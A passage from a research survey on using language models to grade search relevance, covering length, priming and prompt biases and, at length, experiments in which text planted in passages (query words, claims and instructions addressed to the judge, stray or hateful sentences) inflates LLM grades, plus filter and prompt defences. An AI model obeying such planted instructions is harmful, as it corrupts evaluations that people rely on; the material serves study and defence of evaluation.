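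On that collection, summarising raised GPT-4o's share of 0s from 21% to 26% and its share of 3s from 3% to 5%, bringing both closer to the assessors' shares of 37% and 9%. Agreement with the human grades did not change. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.493 before and after. A preference for longer text would not explain the increase in 3s, because summaries are shorter. One possible reason is UMBRELA's extra instruction that a passage with side material cannot earn a 3. Summarising removes such material, and expansion may add some. Neither study tested this explanation.

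Llama 3.1 8B was much less stable. On the 2020 collection, it rated 54% of the full passages, 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token summaries as 0. A consistent preference for long or short text could not explain those numbers.

The order of the systems changed little when GPT-4o was the judge. With 80-token summaries, tau with the human nDCG@10 ranking rose from 0.892 to 0.922 on the 2019 track and was almost unchanged on the 2020 track, at 0.937 compared with 0.938. The top of the ranking changed more. Rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the leading systems more weight, fell from 0.79 to 0.70 on the 2020 track.

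A preference for length distorts a comparison only if one system returns longer passages than another. The effect is probably small in a collection of short passages with fixed boundaries. It could be larger when a company compares two versions of its own search system and one version splits documents into longer passages.

### An answer without the query's words

LLM judges might mistake surface features, such as length or words shared with the query, for relevance. Yu and colleagues designed a test to separate the effect of shared words from that of meaning. They took passages that both the assessors and the models had graded non-relevant and added one sentence to the beginning of each.

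The sentence came in three versions. The first answered the query without using any of its content words. Gemini wrote these sentences and people checked that they were correct. The second did not answer the query but put all the query's content words into a fixed template, stating that the terms "are shown together as an example of word grouping in text data". The third was just the query.

Most of the models gave a 1 or 2 to passages that began with a real answer in different words. The template sentence alone raised grades substantially, though it contains nothing useful to a searcher. The bare query had the strongest effect and often produced a 3.

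Yu and colleagues interpret the 1s and 2s in the first condition as failures to recognise a real answer. This is only partly fair, because one correct sentence at the start of an irrelevant passage is an answer buried in other material. A 1 is too low for that, but a 2 is arguably right. The other two conditions are less debatable because neither the template nor the query answers anything, and a 3 for a repeated question is plainly wrong.

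### Voice, date and machine-written text

Yu and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite passages in the active and the passive voice. The two versions had nearly identical effects on the grades, so the researchers found no preference for either voice.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* reports a similar null result for machine-written text, which a judge might be expected to favour because it resembles the judge's own prose. The test used 4,000 query–passage pairs, 500 from each human grade in each of the two Deep Learning years. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites did not receive higher grades. If anything, slightly more rewrites than originals received low grades.

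The same researchers then ranked each query's results in the best possible order according to the human grades, and replaced the passages with their rewritten versions. On the 2019 data, the judge's nDCG@10 for this ranking was 0.868 with the rewrites and 0.883 with the originals. On the 2020 data, it was 0.825 with the rewrites and 0.818 with the originals. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment covers one rewriting model and one judge, both now old, and it relies on earlier human checks that this kind of rewriting leaves relevance unchanged. However, the two models are from the same family, where a preference for the rewrites should be easiest to find. Separately, the study found that its judges favoured rankers built on LLMs.

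A document's date may also affect how LLMs judge it. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* cites work by Fang and colleagues in which LLMs favoured documents with more recent dates. That preference could be correct for a query about current events.

### Documents graded in one batch

Sending several documents in one prompt saves money, but each grade can then depend on the neighbouring documents. Scholer and colleagues found the same problem in human assessors, who graded documents more generously just after seeing poor ones, an effect known as threshold priming.

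Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether earlier passages affect the grades that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 give to later ones. They used ten queries from the 2019 Deep Learning track and ran 20 trials for each. In every trial, they drew four or eight passages with a human grade of 2 and had the model grade them twice, changing only the preceding passages, which had grade 0 in one run and grade 3 in the other.

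GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama gave the same passages lower grades after good passages than after bad ones. The effect was statistically significant in all three batch arrangements, though weaker in Llama. With four passages before and four after, each of these models showed the effect on eight or nine of the ten queries. For one query, about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, no model showed it, and GPT-4 gave slightly higher grades after good passages.

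The larger Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, showed the effect with four passages before and four after, but no significant difference with four and eight (p = 0.434) and a reversed effect with eight and eight (p = 0.049). These results contradict the abstract, which claims the effect for every model and arrangement. The p-value for the reversal is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that it is weak evidence for a real reversal, but the eight-and-eight arrangement still shows no sign of priming.

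A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, tried to reduce priming by telling the model to imitate a personality. It tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries from the 2021 and 2022 tracks. A highly agreeable personality reduced priming in all eight experimental settings for both Llama models, but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across models, reducing priming in six of the eight settings for each. These counts don't show how large the reductions were, and the study did not check whether the grades became more accurate.

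Grading each document in its own prompt is a simpler fix, because no other document is there to affect the grade. If that costs too much, organisers can shuffle the pool before forming batches, which turns most of the effect into random error. Batching each run's top results together would be the worst choice, because it would shrink the gap between strong and weak systems. A strong system's documents would follow other good documents and get lower grades, while a weak system's would follow bad ones and get higher grades.

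### The wording of the prompt

Thomas and colleagues found that paraphrases of one good prompt could change kappa by more than 0.2. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) tested a wider range of wording. They gave the same guidelines to 15 people with publications in information retrieval and to 15 language models, and asked each to write one prompt for binary grading, one for four-level grading and one for comparing two passages. They discarded the contributors whose prompts were unusable and ran the remaining 24 prompts for each task on GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B.

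With GPT-4o on the two-value task, prompts written by language models averaged a kappa of 0.434, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Prompts written by people averaged 0.270, with a standard deviation of about 0.31. This wide spread suggests that some of the human prompts failed outright instead of being slightly worse. On the four-grade task, GPT-4o averaged 0.215 with both groups of prompts, and kappa varied little within each group.

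Arabzadeh and Clarke write that four-grade judging was the most sensitive to wording, but the variances they report are larger for the other two tasks in nearly every case. Their description fits the small models better if changes are measured relative to the average, which was low. Mistral's kappa on the four-grade task was close to zero whoever wrote the prompt, so even small changes were proportionally large. UMBRELA was among the best four-grade prompts on all three models, which is a reason besides convenience to use it.

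Using the same badly worded prompt for every run mostly makes the judgments less accurate. The evaluation becomes unfair if organisers change the prompt between runs, or if they try several prompts and choose one after seeing which systems score higher with each.

### An assigned persona

Prompts often open by telling the model who it is supposed to be. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes relevance grades. They put "You are acting as" and a persona in front of the UMBRELA prompt and had six models grade 80-token summaries from the 2020 Deep Learning and 2024 RAG collections. Some personas suited the query or its subject area, one was a careful checker of evidence, and one was a professional search-quality rater. Others were deliberately irrelevant, such as a designer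 of nightclub interiors for a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing.

Most grades stayed close to those from the plain prompt, and no persona helped every model. GPT-4o did worse with every persona. Depending on the persona, it agreed with the assessors better than with the plain prompt on only 20% to 37% of the 2020 queries and 13% to 26% of the 2024 queries. Qwen 2.5 72B did better with most personas on the 2020 queries. Its best result, an improvement on 74% of those queries, came from personas chosen to be irrelevant, so expertise does not explain the gain.

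The larger models' system rankings still mostly agreed with the human ranking when personas were added to the prompt. With GPT-4o on the 2020 track, tau with the human ranking was 0.937 for the plain prompt and between 0.866 and 0.952 with personas. Llama 3.1 8B was less stable, with tau falling from 0.902 for the plain prompt to as low as 0.627 with the persona that checks evidence. Ignoring ties, this means that it put about 19% of system pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking, up from 5%.

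*Judging with Personality and Confidence* reports somewhat better results for personality traits. Low agreeableness, which amounts to telling the model to be critical, improved agreement most consistently across five models. It raised DeepSeek-v3's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308 on the LLMJudge data, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.246 to 0.283 on the 2019 track. These gains are small, but they make sense if such judges are mainly too lenient. The same instruction could make an already strict judge worse.

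### How chat evaluation dealt with length

Researchers who evaluate chatbots encountered the length problem earlier and developed a correction for it. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, an LLM judge compares a chat model's answer to each instruction with a fixed baseline model's answer. The model's score is its win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers its answer. Developers could raise the win rate by making answers longer. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), GPT-4 as a judge tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality.

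Dubois and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

log-odds of a win = model term + instruction term + length term.

The evaluators then set the length term to zero, which gives the win rate the regression would predict if both answers were equally long. For a hypothetical model whose model and instruction terms add up to 0.2 and whose long answers add another 0.6, the raw win rate is 69% and the length-controlled win rate is 55%. The correction raised the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

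Correcting for length may remove some credit that long answers deserve. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. Its experiments indicate that length affects the judge's choice through the amount of information, which a reader may well want.

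Studies from 2026 disagree about how much length bias remains. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found it in all five of its 2026 judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a bias of at most about 0.01 on a standard set of chat questions, but warned against generalising to other tasks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. The three studies measured length bias differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. An organiser would have to test the particular judge and prompt they use.

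The chat results are a good reason to check relevance judges for the same weakness, but the correction doesn't transfer directly. A chatbot can pad any answer, whereas a search system chooses among existing documents, and a longer document has more room to contain what the searcher wants. In a regression on machine grades alone, the length term would absorb that real advantage along with any bias. Padding can also keep a passage from getting the top grade, so a single term that always increases with length may not fit the grades well. With some human grades, researchers could run a more useful test of whether the judge gives higher grades to longer documents among those that people graded the same.

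## Text planted in a document to raise its grade

Document length and prompt wording can bias grades unintentionally, but web authors can also exploit a judge's weaknesses on purpose. Site owners did this to early search engines, most simply by keyword stuffing, or filling pages with words that people searched for. With LLM judges, authors can also write text addressed to the judge, because the page's text becomes part of the judge's prompt.

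Researchers have tested three kinds of injection. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | What the author adds | Example for "how long to hard-boil an egg" |
|---|---|---|
| Query words | The query itself, or its words one by one | A page on car batteries contains the query |
| Instructions to the judge | A claim about the page's grade, or a command to the grader | A page on car batteries claims to deserve the top grade |
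| Off-topic sentences | Unrelated text inside a passage that answers the query | A good passage on boiling eggs opens with a sentence about car batteries |

Authors can add query words or instructions to get a high grade for a page that hasn't earned one. An off-topic sentence, such as an advertisement, doesn't raise the grade, but an author can add it to a passage that already deserves a good grade so that readers will see it. It isn't obvious that the judge is wrong to leave the grade high.

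### Query words in useless text

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models current in mid-2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and two models each from Anthropic (Claude 3), Meta (Llama 3) and Cohere (Command R). Each model graded pages with three prompts. The basic prompt consisted of the four grade definitions and a request for a number. The rationale prompt had the model explain its grade before giving it. The utility prompt, adapted from Bing's, had the model imagine writing a report on the subject and score the page for match and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade.

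The first test was ordinary grading of 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. The assessors had labelled 33% of these relevant. GPT-4o labelled 32% to 41% relevant, depending on the prompt, and Command R+ labelled 70% to 84%. Many of the false positives contained the query's words but nothing useful. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's false positives contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly rejected and 74% for those it correctly accepted.

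To test whether the query words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues drew 100 random words from a corpus of American English for each of the 53 queries from 2021 and inserted the query at a random point. Apart from the query, these passages are gibberish, so the only defensible grade is 0.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 14 of these 53 meaningless passages, or 26%. Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could be from roughly 16% to 40%, but even the low end is alarming. GPT-4 made this mistake less often with the other two prompts, and also when the researchers scattered the query's words through the passage instead of keeping them together. GPT-4o made the mistake far less often than GPT-4.

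Alaofi and colleagues ran the same test on real passages. For each combination of model and prompt, they took 50 passages that both the assessors and the model had graded non-relevant, and added the query or its words. Every model made more errors on these than on the random words, but the errors were milder. GPT-4 mostly gave the passages a 1, which is arguably a minor mistake because a search system had returned each passage for its query and the added words make it look related.

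Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, repeated the experiment with the same basic prompt, using a slightly later GPT-4o (from August 2024) and Llama 3.1 8B. They added the query or its keywords to unrelated passages and to random words from the 2019 and 2020 tracks' passage collection, at the start, middle or end, and up to three times. GPT-4o gave a 3 to at most 0.2% of the passages in any condition, and a 2 or 3 to at most 1%. Llama gave a 2 or 3 to fewer than 6% in every condition except keywords at the end of random words, where the share rose to 22% for no clear reason.

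Newer models aren't necessarily as resistant as GPT-4o. The small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* often gave a non-relevant passage a grade of 3 when it began with the bare query.

The form of the query also matters. Most Deep Learning queries are questions or short phrases, but Tamber and Lin also used two collections, SciFact and Climate-FEVER, whose queries are claims to be checked. When they inserted SciFact queries into passages, Llama gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 25% of unrelated passages and 40% of random-word passages. The same insertion succeeded at most about 2% of the time with Deep Learning queries. A likely reason is that an inserted claim looks like a statement supporting the query, while an inserted question provides no answer. To save money, Tamber and Lin tested only Llama on SciFact and Climate-FEVER, so GPT-4o's behaviour on those collections is unknown.

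GPT-4o was less resistant when the passage was already fairly good. Tamber and Lin added the query to the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2. The grade rose to 3 for 46% of them and fell below 2 for about 6%. The repeated query gives the searcher no new information, so this fits the definition of injection. The test is also closer to what a website owner would do, since someone who wants visitors for a query usually has a page on the subject.

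Raising a grade from 2 to 3 does limited damage. If a system returns three documents with true grades of 2, 3 and 2, and the judge gives the first one a 3, nDCG rises from 0.93 to 1.00. In the earlier example, where a useless document in first place got a 3, nDCG rose from 0.68 to 1.00.

### Claims and instructions addressed to the judge

To test instructions, Alaofi and colleagues put a sentence before each passage claiming that the passage met the definition of the top grade. Averaged over the three prompts, all the large models except Command R+ gave a 0 to every random-word passage and made fewer errors on real non-relevant passages than when query words were added. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, gave unusable replies for about half of the random-word passages. The researchers excluded those replies, so its error rate covers only the other half.

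That sentence was a claim about the passage, which a judge can reject. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) instead used instructions modelled on a public competition for fooling LLM judges. Their judges were two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with the UMBRELA prompt and another that grades by separate criteria. The passages came from the 2022 Deep Learning track, and the planted text was in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai or Vietnamese. The study, from July 2026, describes itself as preliminary.

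| Planted text | False positives, GPT-OSS-20B | False positives, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% (19% in the paper's text) | 26% (23% in the paper's text) |
| Query phrase, English | 27% | 38% |
| Query phrase, seven other languages | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction, English | 69% | 54% |
| Instruction, Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Instruction, six other languages | 18–28% | 31–54% |

The paper gives two different baselines for passages without planted text. Its results table lists 22% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen, but its description of the method lists 19% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The three-point gap doesn't affect the conclusion about English instructions, but it matters for small effects. For example, the English query phrase raised GPT-OSS's false positives by 5 points from the 22% baseline but by 8 points from the 19% baseline.

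Vo and colleagues write that injections consistently raise false positives across all languages and models. This is true for Qwen on either baseline, but too strong for GPT-OSS, where instructions in Irish (21%), Swahili (18%) and Thai (22%) did not raise the rate above the 22% in the table. GPT-OSS was most vulnerable to English instructions and Qwen to Russian ones, so results from testing a judge in one language may not hold in others.

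Vo and colleagues also don't specify whether the percentages are shares of the non-relevant passages or of all passages. In the sample that Alaofi and colleagues took from the same track, 73% of passages were non-relevant. If Vo and colleagues counted all passages and had a similar proportion of non-relevant ones, a rate of 69% would mean that nearly every non-relevant passage was judged relevant.

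In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were generally more vulnerable to planted instructions, though the models they tested were ranking several documents against each other rather than grading one at a time.

None of these studies measured how planted text changes an LLM judge's ranking of systems, but the formula for measured precision gives a rough estimate. In the earlier example, system B, with a true precision of 0.50 against A's 0.60, tied with A once its f rose by 0.14. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, an English instruction added 47 points to GPT-OSS's false positive rate. If planted text raised f by the same amount for each document containing it, B would tie with A when about 30% of B's non-relevant documents, and none of A's, contained such an instruction. If A's true precision were only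 0.51, 3% would be enough.

A 30% difference between two ordinary search systems seems very unlikely, but a 3% difference is easier to imagine, for instance if only one of them favours commercial pages. It is still an open question how often real web pages contain text aimed at relevance judges. These experiments didn't address it, because the researchers planted all the text themselves.

### Why agreement with people misses the problem

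Judges that agreed better with people tended to make smaller errors on the planted-text tests. Across 27 combinations of model and prompt, Alaofi and colleagues found that the correlation between kappa, their measure of agreement, and average error was -0.68 for query words and -0.58 for instructions. Squaring these correlations shows that kappa accounts for only about 46% of the variation in error for query words and 34% for instructions, so good agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge is hard to fool.

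Some of that relationship may only reflect the difference between weak and strong models. If so, an organiser choosing between several good judges would learn even less from kappa than the correlations suggest. The basic prompt, for example, was the cheapest and did well on kappa, but it was much easier to fool than its kappa suggested.

Ordinary agreement tests can't detect a weakness that their passages don't trigger. Few passages in an old test collection contain the query word for word surrounded by nonsense, and probably none contains a message to a language model. A judge can therefore score well on these passages and still give a 3 to a page that contains either one. This is why Alaofi and colleagues recommend testing gullibility separately.

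### One random sentence in a good passage

Tamber and Lin's most striking results come from inserting off-topic sentences. For each query, they took the passage that the judge scored highest and inserted a sentence drawn at random from the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, the web collection behind the Deep Learning tracks. They repeated this with five sentences per query. An average passage in the collection has 3.5 sentences and 58 words, so an added sentence is a noticeable part of the text.

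| Inserted text | GPT-4o: grade 3 | GPT-4o: grade 2 or 3 | Llama 3.1 8B: grade 3 | Llama 3.1 8B: grade 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at the start | 53% | 98% | 23% | 60% |
| One sentence in the middle | 32% | 95% | 25% | 71% |
| One sentence at the end | 31% | 96% | 18% | 60% |
| Two sentences at the start | 56% | 99% | 13% | 62% |

GPT-4o was more tolerant of a stray sentence at the start of a passage than at the end, and adding a second sentence didn't lower its grades. Tamber and Lin find both results counterintuitive, since more irrelevant material should make a passage less relevant. The difference between one sentence and two is only 2.5 points, though, so it is safer to conclude that the second sentence didn't lower the grades than that it raised them.

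The study doesn't report the grades of these passages before the insertion. If they all started with a 3, 47% of them lost it when the stray sentence was added at the start. If some started with a 2, fewer lost a 3. The missing grades matter most for Llama. Tamber and Lin also added a random sentence to passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words that GPT-4o had written to be perfectly relevant. GPT-4o gave a 3 to between 93% and 100% of them, while Llama gave a 3 to only 1% of the 50-word passages and a 2 or 3 to 95%. Llama may have marked these passages down because of the inserted sentence, or it may seldom have given them a 3 even without it.

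Still, the experiment with written passages shows that an attacker does not need to find and copy a relevant page, because a language model can write one.

A planted passage must also rank high enough for the judge to see it. Tamber and Lin tested nine search models, five that retrieve passages and four that reorder results. Depending on the model, the altered passage still made the top five 33% to 74% of the time with one random sentence at the start, and 54% to 97% of the time with the sentence at the end. Passages like these could easily reach a pool, although GPT-4o gave fewer 3s when the sentence was at the end, the best position for ranking.

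In another comparison, the planted sentences were hateful statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of toxic text. GPT-4o graded 41% of passages with a hateful sentence as a 3, compared with 63% of passages with a random sentence of similar length. It graded 96% of the first group and 99% of the second as a 2 or 3. Llama's grades barely differed between the two groups.

### The right grade for a contaminated passage

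Tamber and Lin count an attack as successful if one of these passages gets a grade of 3, or, by a looser standard, at least a 2. Under the TREC definitions, neither grade is clearly wrong for such a passage.

A 3 requires a passage dedicated to the query, while a 2 allows an answer buried in other material. On a strict reading, a passage with a sentence about something else is no longer dedicated to the query, so it should get a 2. GPT-4o's grade would then be one too high in 53% of cases when the sentence came first. But passages cut from web pages often include bits of menus and cookie notices, and a person grading one might ignore a stray sentence as they would ignore those. On this lenient reading, the 3s are right and the 45% of passages that received a 2 were graded too low.

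No people graded the altered passages, so the experiment doesn't show which reading assessors would apply. Under either reading, a passage that fully answered the query before the insertion still answers it afterwards, so it should count as relevant on the two-value scale. By that standard, GPT-4o's 98% is a good result.

People may want a grade to measure more than relevance. An unexpected sentence about car insurance in a passage about eggs is weak evidence that someone has tampered with the page or assembled it carelessly. The UMBRELA prompt and the utility prompt of Alaofi and colleagues both include trustworthiness as a criterion, so a lower grade would make sense there, though the four definitions don't specify how much lower. The basic prompt that Tamber and Lin used doesn't mention trust, so it is hard to call GPT-4o wrong for ignoring it.

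Harm is separate from relevance. A passage that gives the right boiling time and then insults an ethnic group is relevant, but few search companies would want to show it.

| What the grade is supposed to measure | Random sentence added | Hateful sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is there | 3 | 3 |
| Whether the passage is also free of other material | 2 | 2 |
| Relevance and trustworthiness together | 2 or lower, with no fixed rule | 2 or lower, with no fixed rule |
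| Whether the passage is fit to show people | 2 or 3 | 0 |

UMBRELA's extra instruction, which reserves a 3 for passages entirely about the topic, supports the second row. A judge with that instruction should give fewer 3s to contaminated passages than a judge with the basic prompt did, but Tamber and Lin didn't test this.

Using a single grade for both relevance and harmful content misleads developers. If a hateful sentence turns a 3 into a 0, a developer looking at the scores will conclude that the system failed to find an answer, when it did find one on a page that the company doesn't want to show. The developer might then try to fix the wrong thing. A relevance grade with a separate flag for harmful content would prevent this, and it would let a search company remove the page while an academic test collection keeps the relevance grade.

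The distinction also affects how worrying the results are. GPT-4 was wrong on every row of the table when it gave gibberish the top grade, whereas GPT-4o's relevance grade was off by at most one grade when it gave a 3 to a good passage containing an odd sentence. The bigger risk from off-topic sentences is to readers, who may trust whatever appears in a highly ranked passage.

### What cautious prompts and filters cost

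The easiest defence is to change the prompt. Tamber and Lin added instructions for GPT-4o to give a 0 to passages with harmful content irrelevant to the query, and not to give a 3 to passages with completely unrelated content. They then averaged the results over different positions and numbers of inserted sentences.

| | 2019 track, basic prompt | 2019 track, cautious prompt | 2020 track, basic prompt | 2020 track, cautious prompt |
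|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences: grade 3 | 43% | 10% | 42% | 11% |
| Random sentences: grade 2 or 3 | 97% | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Hateful sentences: grade 3 | 24% | 1% | 24% | 1% |
| Hateful sentences: grade 2 or 3 | 77% | 17% | 78% | 17% |
| Average error against human grades | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

Tamber and Lin describe the remaining success rates as arguably high, which seems too pessimistic for random sentences. The new rule forbids only a grade of 3 in that case, so a 2 is allowed, and the judge gave a 3 about one time in ten. For hateful sentences, the rule requires a 0, and at least 17% of the grades were still wrong.

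The last row shows that the cautious prompt made grading worse on the tracks' own passages, where the average distance from the human grades grew by 13% on the 2019 data and 22% on the 2020 data. Tamber and Lin leave the cause for further study. GPT-4o may have applied the rule about unrelated content to legitimate passages that contained leftovers from a web page. If so, the cautious prompt could also create differential error, because it would penalise systems that return more of these passages.

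Another defence is to remove suspicious passages before they reach the judge. Tamber and Lin trained two small classifiers to detect planted text. Both were trained on planted queries and keywords, one with random off-topic sentences as well and the other with hateful ones. Each classifier was best at detecting the kind of text it was trained on. On the Deep Learning data, the classifier trained on random sentences missed less than 1% of the passages containing such sentences, while the one trained on hateful sentences missed about a quarter of them. On TREC-COVID, a collection of scientific articles about the pandemic, the classifier trained on random sentences missed 9%.

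The classifiers also flagged unaltered passages, usually less than 2% of them, but the classifier trained on hateful sentences flagged 13% of FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers whose contributors often write informally and sometimes coarsely. The classifier trained on random sentences flagged only 1.2% of MS MARCO, but that is more than 100,000 of its 8.8 million passages. If planted text is rare, nearly all the passages that such a filter removes will be unaltered, and the systems that found them will lose credit.

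Vo and colleagues tried a less drastic method called PromptArmor, in which a language model finds and deletes planted text before the judge grades the rest. It worked well against planted instructions. With English instructions, false positives fell from 69% to 25% for GPT-OSS and from 54% to 30% for Qwen. In the other languages, they fell to 19–20% for GPT-OSS and 28–29% for Qwen, close to the rates without planted text.

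Query words were harder to filter out. The standard filter looked for commands, so it usually left in phrases that could belong in the passage. After the researchers told it to look for planted queries, it removed nearly all the exact copies, but it did less well with reworded queries and with irrelevant text written to resemble a normal passage. For irrelevant text of this kind in English, the false positive rate after filtering was 24% for GPT-OSS and 35% for Qwen. Vo and colleagues don't report the rates without the filter for the reworded queries or the irrelevant text, so it isn't clear how much the filter helped with either. An author who can guess what a filter looks for can often write text that it misses.

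Filtering has drawbacks here as well. Vo and colleagues read some of the filtered passages and found that the model had sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text when there was nothing to remove. GPT-OSS's false negative rate, the share of relevant passages it missed, was 3% without planted text, according to the paper's table, and mostly between 4% and 7% after filtering. The paper's text gives the first figure as 5%, so the increase could be small.

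The paper didn't measure how the filter affects grades when no passage contains planted text. Its table leaves that row blank because there was no attack to stop. That row may be the most important one for someone running an evaluation, since most passages in the pool will probably contain no planted text.

### Judges released in 2026

No published test of planted text appears to use a frontier model from 2026 to grade relevance. Vo and colleagues worked in 2026 but used open models well behind the frontier by then. The closest evidence comes from judges that compare answers to questions.

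In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and added a note to the evaluator, a fake system message or a claim of correctness to the wrong one. An attack succeeded if a judge that had picked the right answer switched to the wrong one. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading.

| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message | Claim to be correct |
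|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |

On the same test, the note changed 77% of the correct choices made by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The 300 test items came from established benchmarks, but Subramanian wrote the planted text himself and ran the test only once. The test is still good evidence that crude instructions rarely change the choices of the best 2026 judges when the judges' prompt includes a warning.

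The warning may have worked too well. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88% when the note was present, which suggests that it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. This helped here because the planted text was always in the wrong answer. In a search evaluation, the same reaction could lower the grade of an article that quotes planted instructions to explain how they work.

Subramanian also tested 14 cheaper models that return probabilities for fixed choices and generate no text. Such models are attractive for grading very large pools. The note changed between 0% and 4.7% of correct choices for five of them and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. The most vulnerable, Mercury-Decide, was the third most accurate. Like kappa in the experiments by Alaofi and colleagues, accuracy on clean material was a poor predictor of a judge's vulnerability.

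Judges that resist planted instructions can still be swayed by other planted text. In another test by Subramanian, adding a made-up reference to the worse of two answers changed about 30% of the choices of every generative judge from 2026, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. A fake reference contains no command for a judge to ignore, and it imitates a real reference, which legitimately makes a text more credible. Relevance prompts that ask about trustworthiness might be especially vulnerable, but no one seems to have tested this.

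Models also differ widely in how easily planted text sways their reviews of scientific papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that instructions planted in low-scoring papers substantially inflated the scores from several models and softened their criticism, while GPT-5.4 was much more resistant. The wording of the instruction made the biggest difference, so a judge that resists one phrasing may not resist another.

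A newer version of a model is not necessarily safer. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of several models as relevance judges on ordinary passages and found no consistent improvement. With the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 track, Gemini Flash matched the human grade most often in version 3.6, at 48%, and less often in versions 3.7 and 3.8. These results cover only accuracy, so an organiser who switches to a new version would need to test both its accuracy and its resistance to planted text.

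## Systems that rank with the judge that grades them

Unlike web authors, who have to change a page to change its grade, the builder of a search system can get a better score just by ranking with a copy of the judge. In many search systems, a fast method such as BM25 picks candidates, perhaps a hundred per query, and a slower model called a re-ranker puts them in a better order. An LLM judge can serve as the re-ranker without modification, because sorting the candidates by grade produces a ranking.

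If a system ranks results with the same judge that scores it, the score will be high whether or not searchers like the results. This problem, called circularity, affects fairly accurate judges as well as poor ones, so choosing a better model doesn't remove it.

### The argument

The case against scoring systems this way has three premises and a conclusion:

- Grading a passage and ranking it are the same prediction.
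- Evaluations such as TREC let participants use any automatic method.
- A system that ranks by the judge's own grades gets a near-perfect score from that judge.
- Therefore the judge's scores can't show that a system has become better than the judge.

The claim that grading and ranking are the same comes from Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He writes that asking a computer whether a document is relevant is "no different than using a computer to retrieve documents and ...". A search system predicts which documents people will find relevant. An assessor also makes a prediction, though a better-informed one, about whether a document would belong in a hypothetical report. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as the truth and measures the other against it. Researchers could swap the two and measure how well the assessor reproduces the system's results.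 Soboroff argues that researchers who really believed a model was a good judge of relevance would use it as the search system.

The conclusion holds even if grading and ranking are different skills, because anyone can sort passages by their grades. A run sorted by human grades would also get a perfect score, but participants can't get those grades before they submit, whereas they can run a public judge like UMBRELA as often as they like.

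*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* raised the circularity problem in 2023 and offered two reasons why it might not arise. The judge might cost too much to use as a search system, or it might have more information than the systems it grades. The paper noted that cost is no obstacle when the judge only has to reorder a few documents. In the TREC 2024 RAG Track, where a run contained 100 passages for each of 301 queries, grading a whole run would take about 30,000 calls to the model, which a research team could easily manage. Giving the judge extra information is a better solution but harder to arrange.

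Dietz illustrates the third premise with a deliberately silly example. Suppose an evaluation defined the relevant documents as the top 20 in BM25's ranking. BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search system.

### Why no system can beat the answer key

Soboroff states as a theorem that ranking documents by their grades in the answer key gives the highest score the metric allows. A system that is better than the key must differ from it somewhere, and those differences can lower its score but never raise it.

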